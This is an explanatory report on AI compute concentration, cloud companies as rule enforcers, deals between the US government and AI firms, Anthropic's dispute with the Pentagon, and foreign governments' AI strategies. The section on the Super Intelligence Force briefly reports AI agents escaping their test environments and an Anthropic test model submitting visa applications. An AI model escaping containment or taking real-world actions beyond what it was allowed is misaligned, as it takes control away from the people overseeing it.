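A company with spare computing capacity can decide which lab grows. In spring 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100 equivalents, from SpaceX, which trains competing models. The data centre's capacity equalled a quarter of what Anthropic had been using a few months earlier. From early 2027 SpaceX could take it back on 90 days' notice.

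Cloud companies sometimes cut customers off. Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler in January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, and Parler was offline for weeks. A frontier lab would find it much harder than Parler did to switch providers, because few other companies have enough spare chips. Long contracts give the largest labs more protection from being cut off than a start-up that rents by the month has.

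Scarcity also lets owners charge more. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI thinks demand from OpenAI and Anthropic was the most likely cause. Labs that had fixed their prices in advance would have avoided the increase. The largest cloud companies also pay 5% to 10% less for Nvidia servers than neoclouds do, according to estimates that Epoch uses in its calculations.

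Marciniak points out that a cloud company with its own models can also reserve scarce chips for those models and build the models into software its customers already use. Google has to divide its chips between DeepMind and its competitors. So far it has sold Anthropic a great deal of capacity, which suggests that rental income and a valuable stake in a rival can matter more to Google than holding that rival back. Google might be less generous to a lab in which it owned no shares.

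### Cloud companies as enforcers

The same concentration could make AI rules easier to enforce. In the 2024 paper *Governing Through the Cloud*, Lennart Heim and colleagues propose that cloud companies act as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators. The cloud companies would protect models from theft, keep records of large customers, check what those customers report about their training runs, and restrict or end service to any that break the rules.

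Part of this requires little more than a bill. Suppose a rule applies to any model that takes more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, the threshold in California's 2025 law on frontier AI. An H100 can do at most 1.979 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit calculations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. With 100,000 chips, a lab would reach the threshold in:

10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 1.26 million seconds, or about 15 days

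Training such a model with 1,000 chips would take four years. A company that wants to train one in a reasonable time has to rent a very large number of chips at once, and its cloud provider will know. Rules for the five largest owners plus CoreWeave and SpaceX would cover about 78% of the world's AI computing power.

A cloud company can't tell from a bill how a customer is using its chips, because running a finished model for millions of users can take as many chips as training a new one. The company would need more technical information, which customers might not want to share. A lab could also divide its work among several cloud companies, each of which would see only part of it.

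A bigger difficulty is that Google, Meta and SpaceX mostly train on their own chips. OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for just under half of the computing power that the five labs used. For most of the rest, the company checking the lab would also own it. Google would also inspect Anthropic, a competitor, and could learn useful things about how Anthropic trains its models. Regulators would probably need independent inspectors in both cases.

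### Will it stay concentrated?

CoreWeave is the best evidence that a newcomer can grow. It had 17,000 chips at the end of 2022 and about 520,000 three years later. Nvidia said its growth in the quarter to January 2026 came mainly from customers outside the top five. But CoreWeave, reportedly larger than the next 15 American and European neoclouds combined, owned only about 4% of the world's AI computing power. The five largest companies' share rose by eight percentage points in the years CoreWeave was growing fastest, and they also rent some of the neoclouds' capacity.

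The hyperscalers' own chips make chip design less concentrated but ownership of computing power more concentrated. Without Google's TPUs, the index for chip design would be about 7,100 instead of 4,800. But TPUs supply around three-quarters of Google's computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, and they are the reason Google owns more than anyone else. TSMC also manufactures the TPUs, so they don't reduce the industry's dependence on it.

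Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a better argument against lasting concentration. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka estimated that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. If China's companies own about 5% of the world's AI computing power and are only three months behind, a large share of the chips gives a fairly short lead. Open-weight models also let a neocloud or a university offer a strong model without training one.

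This is weaker evidence about computing power itself, because someone still has to run the downloaded model, and serving millions of people takes many chips. Raschka's comparison also leaves out models that the leading labs haven't released. A short lead can still be worth a lot of money if customers always want the newest model.

Over the next few years, power could shift from the owners to the largest users. Epoch gives a simple illustration in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI computing power and quadruple their use every year, while the total triples. After *t* years their share would be:

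20% × (4 ÷ 3)ᵗ

The two labs' combined share would reach 40% after about two and a half years and 80% in just under five. If the labs were equal in size at that point, the index for use would be at least 2 × 40² = 3,200, ten times the figure for the end of 2025. Epoch doesn't expect such growth to continue indefinitely, because once the labs had used up the slack, quadrupling their computing power every year would require the world to more than double its annual spending on chips and data centres each year. Still, buyers that large could bargain hard with Amazon or Google, and smaller developers would have even less computing power left to rent.

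### A crash, and what regulators could do

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that a fall in demand could increase the concentration of computing power. In a bust like those in the railway industry, he argues, the dominant companies could absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. After the panic of 1893, railways with about a quarter of America's track went bankrupt, and bankers led by J. P. Morgan combined many of them into larger systems.

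The debts behind today's data centres could plausibly concentrate computing power further. A neocloud could fail within months of losing a large tenant, while Google or Microsoft could keep operating on profits from other businesses and buy the neocloud.

Merger rules might not stop them. When companies with shares *a* and *b* merge, the index rises by 2*ab*. If Microsoft owned 11.5% of the world's AI chips and bought CoreWeave with 4.3%, the index would rise by 2 × 11.5 × 4.3 ≈ 99 points. The American guidelines generally presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the index by more than 100 points and leaves it above 1,800. This purchase would meet neither condition. The guidelines also make allowances for buying a failing company when no less harmful buyer can be found.

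But a crash would also hurt the largest companies, since they have guaranteed some of the weaker companies' debts. It would make chips cheap for newcomers too, but newcomers would have less time to use them than internet companies had to use the fibre left over from the telecommunications crash.

Competition authorities besides the FTC have examined ties between cloud companies and AI labs, with limited results. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority closed its review of Microsoft and OpenAI in March 2025, after concluding that Microsoft influenced OpenAI but had not gained control of it. That July, a separate British inquiry recommended investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds should face special competition rules, and in November the European Commission opened investigations into the same two clouds.

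The US Justice Department came closest to separating a cloud company from a lab. After a court ruled that Google had illegally monopolised online search, the department proposed in November 2024 that Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. Anthropic objected that losing Google's support would harm it. In March 2025 the department dropped the demand and asked only for advance notice of future AI investments. Google has kept buying Anthropic shares.

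In their 2024 article *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman favour general rules for parts of the industry, like those the United States has applied to railways and utilities. The rules would include separating businesses at different stages of the supply chain and requiring suppliers to treat customers equally. A 1906 law set a precedent for separation by barring railways from carrying most goods they had produced themselves, so that they could not favour their own coal over a rival's.

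A strict separation rule would require Google to give up DeepMind, and Amazon and Microsoft to sell their shares in Anthropic and OpenAI. The labs would lose some of their richest backers and still face high prices when chips were short, because separation wouldn't create new chips or clouds. An equal-treatment rule would be less disruptive, but regulators would have to work out whether a cloud company had turned a customer away because it had no spare capacity or because the customer was a rival.

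Separating cloud companies from AI labs would leave the number of large clouds unchanged, so governments could still enforce AI rules through a few companies. Those companies would also be more credible inspectors if they no longer owned the labs they inspected.

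## What do the US government and the AI companies give each other?

Private companies own the chips and data centres, but the US government controls several things they can't buy from one another. It issues permits and export licences, gives companies access to the military market, and can press foreign governments on their behalf. In return it gets AI for its armed forces and spy agencies, investment it can announce at home and, since 2025, some company shares and a cut of some sales. Only a few of these exchanges are written down as explicit trades.

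| Who gives | What | Example | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Contracts | Pentagon agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, June and July 2025 | Up to $200 million each |
| Government | Land and permits | Order speeding up federal approval of large data centres and opening federal land to them, July 2025 | Mainly for projects of $500 million or more |
| Government | Export licences | Permission for Nvidia to resume selling its H20 chip to China, August 2025 | Nvidia had taken a $4.5 billion charge when sales stopped |
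| Government | Diplomatic help | Pressure on Canada, which dropped a tax on large digital companies, June 2025 | First payment of about $2 billion |
| Companies | AI for agencies | ChatGPT and Claude for federal offices, August 2025 | $1 for a year |
| Companies | Domestic investment | Stargate, January 2025 | $500 billion announced |
| Companies | Equity | Intel shares, August 2025 | 9.9% of the company for $8.9 billion |
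| Companies | A share of revenue | Nvidia's and AMD's chip sales to China, August 2025 | 15%, later 25% for a stronger chip |

The investment figures are the least reliable part of what the companies offer the government. At a White House dinner in September 2025, Mark Zuckerberg told Trump that Meta would spend at least $600 billion in the United States through 2028. He then told Trump, near an open microphone, that he hadn't been sure which number Trump wanted.

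### Stargate

Trump announced Stargate at the White House on 21 January 2025, his first full day back in office. OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and MGX planned to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years, with $100 billion to start immediately. The companies gave Trump a large investment to announce. The government put in no money, but Trump offered to use emergency declarations to get the project electricity.

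Builders had already been working on the first site, in Abilene, Texas, for about seven months. In September 2025 the partners said part of Abilene was running and named five more sites, bringing their plans to nearly seven gigawatts and more than $400 billion. Abilene's eight buildings can hold about 1.2 gigawatts. Epoch AI gives a cost of $38 billion per gigawatt for a typical data centre, so the finished campus would cost about $46 billion, or 9% of the announced total. Bloomberg reported in March 2026 that OpenAI and Oracle had dropped a plan to expand the campus.

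The Stargate plan was for ten gigawatts over four years. At the end of 2025, after the first year, all of OpenAI's data centres, including those it rented from Microsoft, drew 1.9 gigawatts. Even if Stargate had supplied them all, less than a fifth of the planned capacity was running.

### Shares in Intel and a cut of Nvidia's sales

On 7 August 2025 Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his past investments in Chinese companies. Tan visited Trump four days later. On 22 August the government agreed to take a 9.9% stake in Intel, and Tan kept his job.

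The government paid with grants that Congress had already funded and Intel was expecting to receive. Intel therefore handed over 433.3 million new shares, at $20.47 each, for money it had hoped to get for nothing. Its shares closed that day at $24.80, so the government had an immediate gain on paper:

433.3 million × ($24.80 − $20.47) ≈ $1.9 billion

The government took no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. Intel doesn't train frontier models, but it is the American company with the best chance of reducing the industry's dependence on TSMC.

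Nvidia's payments are stranger because the government collects them on sales it had previously stopped. In April 2025 the government began requiring a licence to export the H20, a weaker AI chip that Nvidia had designed for China. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold in China in return for export licences. In December Trump said Nvidia could also sell the stronger H200 there, in return for a 25% share.

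The arrangement had a doubtful legal basis, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export-control law forbids charging for licences. In January 2026 the administration turned to a 25% tariff on such chips passing through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China.

The first deal probably raised very little. The Chinese authorities discouraged purchases, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20 chips in the quarter to October 2025. Even if all of them went to China, the government's 15% share would come to $7.5 million. H200 sales could bring in more, roughly $250 million for each $1 billion sold, but that is still trivial in a federal budget of about $7 trillion. The precedent matters more than the money, because officials who restrict a chip for security reasons now also have revenue to consider, and chip makers have learned that they can negotiate over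 a restriction.

### Military contracts and the labs' revenue

According to Brookings' *From governance to execution in federal AI policy*, federal agencies had legally committed to pay $7.2 billion under AI contracts by 2026, and those contracts could eventually be worth up to $91.8 billion. The higher figure assumes that agencies use every option in every contract, which they may never do.

Brookings reports that committed money has risen 966% since 2024. That percentage doesn't match its starting figure of $355 million, but it does match the $675 million given in *Federal AI Adoption in 2026*, an account of the same research by the software vendor BP3.

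The Defense Department holds 1,319 of the 1,743 federal AI contracts and 98.9% of their potential value, according to IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026*. Its contracts could be worth an average of $69 million each, compared with less than $3 million at other agencies. Almost all of the spending is classified as professional and technical services or information services, so a good part of it probably goes to contractors and consultants who build systems around other companies' models.

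Anthropic was the first frontier lab to put its models on the government's classified networks. OpenAI and xAI agreed to do the same in February 2026. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements for classified work with OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and the start-up Reflection.

In early June Trump signed a memorandum directing the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and to protect frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries, according to GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). The memorandum therefore gives the labs a customer and some protection. ExecutiveGov reported that the agencies had 120 days to change their buying rules so that they could quickly take on models from several vendors. The memorandum also calls for high-security computing sites and a reserve of AI experts from outside government.

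None of this makes the labs financially dependent on the state. Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million over two years. In the third quarter of 2026 the company's revenue was:

$17 billion ÷ 92 days ≈ $185 million a day

The whole agreement was therefore worth about 26 hours of sales. OpenAI took in $10 billion that quarter, so for it $200 million was just under two days' revenue. Even if the two labs had received all $7.2 billion that agencies had committed to AI, that would be only about 7% of their combined annual revenue at the third-quarter rate.

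Arms makers depend on the US government for revenue much more than frontier labs do. Lockheed Martin gets roughly three-quarters of its sales from the government, so it can hardly afford to refuse the Pentagon's terms. A frontier lab can afford to refuse them if it would lose only the contract.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into the department's AI contracts. Anthropic refused to give up its two limits.

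TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* sums up the quarrel by saying that the Pentagon wanted Claude for autonomous weapons and surveillance. The Pentagon denied this and said that mass surveillance was already illegal, that it had no plans for weapons without human involvement, and that a supplier could not decide which lawful operations the military might carry out.

The law permits much that Anthropic wanted to rule out, even though the two sets of terms sound similar. Agencies can buy commercial records of where people go and what they read online, often without a warrant. Nobody had the staff to turn such records into a profile of every citizen, but an AI model could do much of that work. On weapons, Anthropic said its models were not reliable enough, while the Pentagon did not want a company's judgment of reliability to hold up an operation.

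Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. Officials said that if it didn't, the government might force it to supply Claude under a Korean War-era production law, or declare the company a supply chain risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was essential to national security and the other that it was a danger to it.

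When the deadline passed, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the military six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. The formal notice in March was narrower, covering the use of Claude in military contracts. Croxton noted in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (2026) that the label more often goes to companies with suspected ties to hostile governments.

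OpenAI signed its own agreement for classified networks within hours of the deadline. It accepted all lawful uses but said the contract also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, partly by referring to existing law. After criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added more explicit wording about surveillance. Sam Altman admitted that the timing had looked opportunistic.

Anthropic sued in two courts, because the Pentagon had used two different laws and Congress had assigned challenges under them to different judges.

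In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic in March and ruled on 27 August that they were "illegal and baseless" (ABC News, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). She found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the company's designation as a supply chain risk was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026).

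The ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. But as Popular AI explained in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026), the Pentagon could not turn a contract dispute into a wider punishment by ordering other agencies to cut ties with Anthropic and barring contractors from unrelated business with the company.

The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, finding "ample support" for the label, with one judge dissenting, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. The court's central point was that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations, according to Eastman (2026), *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*. On this reasoning, a company can be a risk because of its terms of use, even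 if it has no foreign ties.

The appeals court upheld Anthropic's exclusion from military contracts, as Reuters reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Because the two decisions rest on different laws, the second does not automatically undo the first. Unless a higher court steps in, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its supply chain but can't use its contractors to cut the company off from everyone else.

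The second kind of sanction would have done far more damage. In March Anthropic's finance chief told the court that the government's measures could reduce the company's 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, many times the value of the Pentagon agreement. Anthropic's sales still grew very fast. It is hard to know how much Lin's early order contributed, but customers had much less reason to leave once she had suspended the measures.

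### Nvidia's board reverses itself

The government's influence on Nvidia extended to the choice of chief executive. Jensen Huang resigned around 11 November 2026 over personal allegations that raised a possible security concern. On 17 November the board's chair, Harvey Jones, told investors that the board did not intend to bring him back.

On Sunday 22 November Trump wrote that Huang's return would be "the best thing for the company" and for the country. The next day the board voted unanimously to reinstate him. Moments before the announcement, Trump let the news slip to a PBS reporter, according to *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026).

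Nvidia said that its board had "received input from senior levels of the United States government" and was now confident that Huang posed no security risk. Nolan reported in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (2026) that Trump said he had "convinced" the board. According to Orton, Trump also cited the attorney general's assurance that officials had no evidence that Huang had broken the law. Huamani and Madhani write in *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO after Trump intervention* (2026) that the board acted "apparently at the behest" of the president, days after it had rejected Huang's offer to return.

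The board had its own reasons, since Nvidia's shares had fallen sharply and many founders and investors, including Elon Musk, wanted Huang back. If the security question was the main obstacle, only the government could remove it, and a board might properly ask it to do so.

But this government decides where Nvidia may sell its chips, and federal agencies were investigating the company at the time. A board in that position would find it hard not to feel pressured by the president's wishes. The public record doesn't show which consideration decided the vote. The board dropped a position it had stated publicly six days earlier.

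Trump also had money at stake. Financial disclosures show that he holds tens of millions of dollars of Nvidia shares, according to CBS News' *Trump owned millions in Nvidia stock as he pressed chip giant* (2026). Filings for early 2026 listed Nvidia purchases among thousands of trades in his accounts. Nvidia's shares rose 31.5% on the day of the reinstatement, adding about $950 billion to the company's value and up to $15 million to Trump's holding, according to The News International's *Trump faces scrutiny for making millions from Nvidia stock* (2026). That gain implies that he held up to $48 million of shares that morning, though disclosure forms give values only in ranges. Some of the gain reversed what he had lost since Huang's resignation.

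When asked about Trump's investments, the White House routinely says that a trust managed by his children holds them and that there is no conflict of interest. The Trump Organization says outside financial institutions choose the trades. This answers the charge that Trump traded on what he knew, but not the concern that he could see from his own filings that he owned the shares when he pressed for Huang's return. The criminal conflict-of-interest law that covers most federal officials exempts the president.

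Nvidia had formed a committee on national security and export controls before Huang returned, and its internal investigation continues. The SEC has reportedly opened a civil inquiry into whether Nvidia's disclosures misled investors.

Trump's support did not protect Huang in Congress. In early December, members of both parties questioned him harshly about Nvidia chips that had allegedly reached China through a company called Megaspeed, and Huang said he had not known. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, thought subpoenas for Nvidia's board were likely, with more hearings once the Democrats take control of Congress in January.

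### The Super Intelligence Force

After a run of incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments, Trump brought the industry's leaders to the White House on 29 September 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding". Basu reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) that the accord sets out four layers of checks on the companies, including outside evaluation and independent board-level supervision. Amodei called the accord only "a start". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

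*Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that the accord contained no penalties or deadlines, and that Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but declined to sign. Days later, according to the same article, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to deal with the companies. It has no budget or legal powers, and it answers to Trump and his chief of staff.

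The four officials who lead it do have powers through their regular jobs. Jay Clayton, the chair, directs national intelligence. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the escaped agents, along with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Emil Michael is the Pentagon's technology chief and negotiated with Anthropic during their dispute. Scott Kupor runs the government's personnel office and used to be a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, a large investor in AI.

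The force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. It asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks, and Michael is to build a system for labs to report breaches, hacks and similar problems early. The force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the leaders warned companies they would not tolerate late reporting, but did not discuss new laws or rules at their first meeting.

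Clayton may let the industry set up its own regulator, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). He used to chair the SEC, which supervises FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, so he would know the model well. FINRA can fine brokers or expel them from the business because federal law requires nearly all of them to belong to it. Without a similar law, an AI self-regulator could only ask its members to comply, and a company that disliked a decision could leave.

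On 3 December, the task force's leaders and the companies added deadlines for four goals to the accord, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), which cites Semafor. The signatories agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, with January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. They also promised to set up internal safety teams by the end of December. But nobody had yet fully defined the "key areas" that the new controls should cover, according to IT之家 in *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面* (2026), so auditors could start work in January before the scope of their audits was settled.

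The AI companies will choose and pay the auditors, as companies do with financial auditors. But they will also write the control standards themselves, whereas financial auditors check accounts against rules that someone else wrote and can lose their licences for careless work.

### Who has the upper hand?

In ordinary purchasing, neither side has much leverage over the other. The Pentagon can choose from several labs, and the June memorandum tells agencies to preserve that choice. The labs hardly need the money. But replacing a model takes time, which is presumably why Trump gave the military six months to stop using Claude.

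The government has much more power over a company when it targets the company's dealings with others. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all military contractors. If Hegseth's first announcement had taken effect as he worded it, they would have had to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which rents most of its computing power from them and sells Claude through their clouds. All three said they would keep offering Claude to customers outside the military, and Microsoft supported Anthropic in court. Anthropic's largest suppliers, two of which already held large stakes in it, helped it defend a safety limit against the state. People who use the term "AGI-industrial complex" usually expect such financial ties to make it harder for a company to defend such a limit.

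Chip makers are more exposed than labs, because an export rule can stop them selling to a whole country. Intel gave up shares two weeks after Trump attacked its chief executive, and Nvidia agreed to pay for licences. Yet the administration also needs Nvidia. Nolan reported that the S&P 500 had risen about 5% by midday on the day Huang returned. Trump points to the stock market as proof of his success, so he has good reason to keep Nvidia's investors happy. He may have overruled the board himself, or the technology industry may have used him to do it.

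The government doesn't act as one body. Anthropic signed the White House accord four days after the appeals court upheld the Pentagon's ban, and by then the FTC was also investigating the company. One of the new bills in Congress would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues write that this would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If they are right, the labs already need informal permission for their most important products, from officials who follow no fixed criteria and whose decisions are hard to appeal.

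The two sides largely agree on some questions. On the day the companies signed the accord, Trump backed a rapid expansion of data centres despite local opposition and said the companies would be good for the places where they built, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The residents who objected had no part in the deal. The companies got support for construction and a safety regime they would largely run themselves, while Trump got their signatures and investment.

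## How do other governments take part?

Most other governments have no frontier lab of their own. They can offer money, electricity, customers and rules, but they need American companies or American licences for most of the rest. China is the exception, with strong labs but too few good chips.

| Government | What it offers | Example | Sum | What it wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Capital, land and electricity | AI campus in Abu Dhabi | About $38 billion per gigawatt at typical costs | Nvidia's best chips |
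| China | State funds, cheap power | Share purchases in the lab Z.ai, March 2025 | About 1.8 billion yuan ($250 million) | Labs and chips that Washington can't cut off |
| European Union and Britain | Subsidies, a large market | AI "gigafactories"; Sovereign AI Fund | €20 billion; £500 million | Some capacity of their own, and safe access to American models |
| Japan | Loans and guarantees | Gas power plant in Ohio | $33 billion of a promised $550 billion | Lower US tariffs |

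### The Gulf

In May 2025 Trump and the UAE's president unveiled the first phase of a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. G42, the UAE's leading AI company, heads the consortium building it, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Stargate UAE, which OpenAI and Oracle are to operate, accounts for one gigawatt of the planned capacity.

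The UAE promised to finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as those it built at home, in return for chips. Epoch AI puts the typical cost of a data centre at $38 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, the full campus would cost $190 billion, and matching it in the United States would cost the same again. The UAE wouldn't have to pay the full amount itself, since its partners would contribute and the projects could borrow.

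The chips arrived slowly at first. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, less than a tenth of what a one-gigawatt site could hold.

On 10 July 2026 the department went much further. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) removed the licence requirement for advanced AI chips for the UAE government and approved companies. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) lists the Emirati company G42, its Emirati subsidiary Core42, Amazon, Apple and xAI among those approved. G42 and Core42 must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply to keep their approval. The department also promised to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, the Emirati fund that has invested in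 three American labs.

The department justified the change partly by the UAE's help against Iran and partly by the UAE's direct investment in the United States, which the department valued at over $1 trillion. That figure probably includes other kinds of holdings or promises, because Japan was the largest direct investor at the end of 2024, with about $800 billion by official US statistics.

Critics of the deal fear that the UAE could rent the campus's computing power to Beijing, Mattone (2026) reported in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*. A Chinese company could use chips in Abu Dhabi over the internet without importing them. The rule keeps other restrictions on who can use the chips and for what, but to enforce them, officials would have to find out who was behind each rental. Making G42 an American company would give US authorities more direct power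 over it.

G42's data-centre company has finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts of the UAE-US AI campus, 4% of the planned five gigawatts, and has begun commissioning them (Telecompaper, *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*). At full capacity, the campus could use as much power as a quarter of the UAE's current demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*). Running at that capacity all year would take about 44 terawatt-hours. The UAE can build power stations, but it can't make the chips. *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) describes how trouble at Nvidia in November threatened to complicate Emirati and Saudi plans.

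### China

China's central government invests through large funds. Its third national chip fund, founded in May 2024, has 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), mostly from the finance ministry, state banks and other state bodies. A separate AI fund of 60 billion yuan followed in January 2025. Local governments also buy shares in labs. In March 2025, state-backed investors from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu took part in deals worth about 1.8 billion yuan (about $250 million) for Z.ai, which spent about $300 million in the part-year that Epoch AI studied. DeepSeek, by contrast, used profits from its founder's hedge fund to grow.

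Some provinces also cut electricity bills by up to half for data centres that use Chinese chips, the Financial Times reported in November 2025. At half price, a Chinese chip that needs twice as much electricity as a foreign one for the same work costs no more to power.

Cheap power can't make up for a shortage of chips. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centres. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that it has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy than Nvidia's for the same work.

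The US government has repeatedly changed its own restrictions. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that the bureau would refuse licences for certain chips with case-by-case review.

Chinese labs have kept close to American ones despite the shortage, though estimates of the gap differ. According to the Free Press Journal's *AI Power Concentrated In Private Firms Poses Strategic Challenge For Western Governments*, the US government's testing centre, CAISI, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models, while DeepSeek, using different tests, put it level with American systems about two months older.

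US officials blame distillation for much of this. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. The developer gets some of the benefit of the strong model's training without paying for it. On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competitors.

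Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026). One unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington saw it as the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Neither side is neutral, and outsiders can't easily measure how much of a model's ability comes from training on another model's answers.

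American companies are adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to adapt. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees called this a security risk, citing Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor as examples, The Record reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. They warned that removing the models later would take years, and wanted to keep them out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure while building up American alternatives. A company can keep using a model it has downloaded whatever the Chinese government does, but it may struggle to detect hidden flaws.

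### Japan, South Korea and Europe

Japan's government agreed in 2025 to provide $550 billion for projects in the United States in return for lower tariffs. The US president chooses the projects. The two countries split the cash from them equally until Japan has recovered its money, and the United States then takes 90%. Most of the money is to come as loans and guarantees from Japanese state lenders. Japan's negotiator expected only 1% to 2%, or $5.5 billion to $11 billion, to be direct investment. The first projects, announced in February 2026, included a $33 billion gas power plant in Ohio. A subsidiary of SoftBank, a large shareholder in OpenAI, is to run the plant.

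Japan planned to spend about ¥1 trillion (roughly $6 billion) over five years on a national AI model. In August 2025, South Korea chose five teams to compete for state support to build one of its own. But its government and companies arranged to buy more than 260,000 Nvidia chips, so even a Korean model would depend on an American supplier.

The European Commission's gigafactory plan sets aside €20 billion to support up to five large AI data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Together they would have about as many chips as the neocloud CoreWeave owned at the end of 2025, though Europe's would be newer. Public money would cover only part of the cost, and private investors would have to provide the rest. iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reports that the Commission has proposed laws to strengthen Europe's own cloud, AI and chip industries, but critics think Europe is years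 behind.

Britain has a £500 million Sovereign AI Fund for British developers, and there is a separate private effort worth £1 billion, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Anthropic takes in £500 million in about four days. A fund of that size can help a start-up or pay for research, but it is too small to turn a developer into a frontier lab.

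### The Fable 5 order

For 18 days in June 2026, the US government restricted foreigners' access to the best American models.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was released for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and was available only to trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June, the US government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including those it employed. Anthropic could not check users' nationality quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed available.

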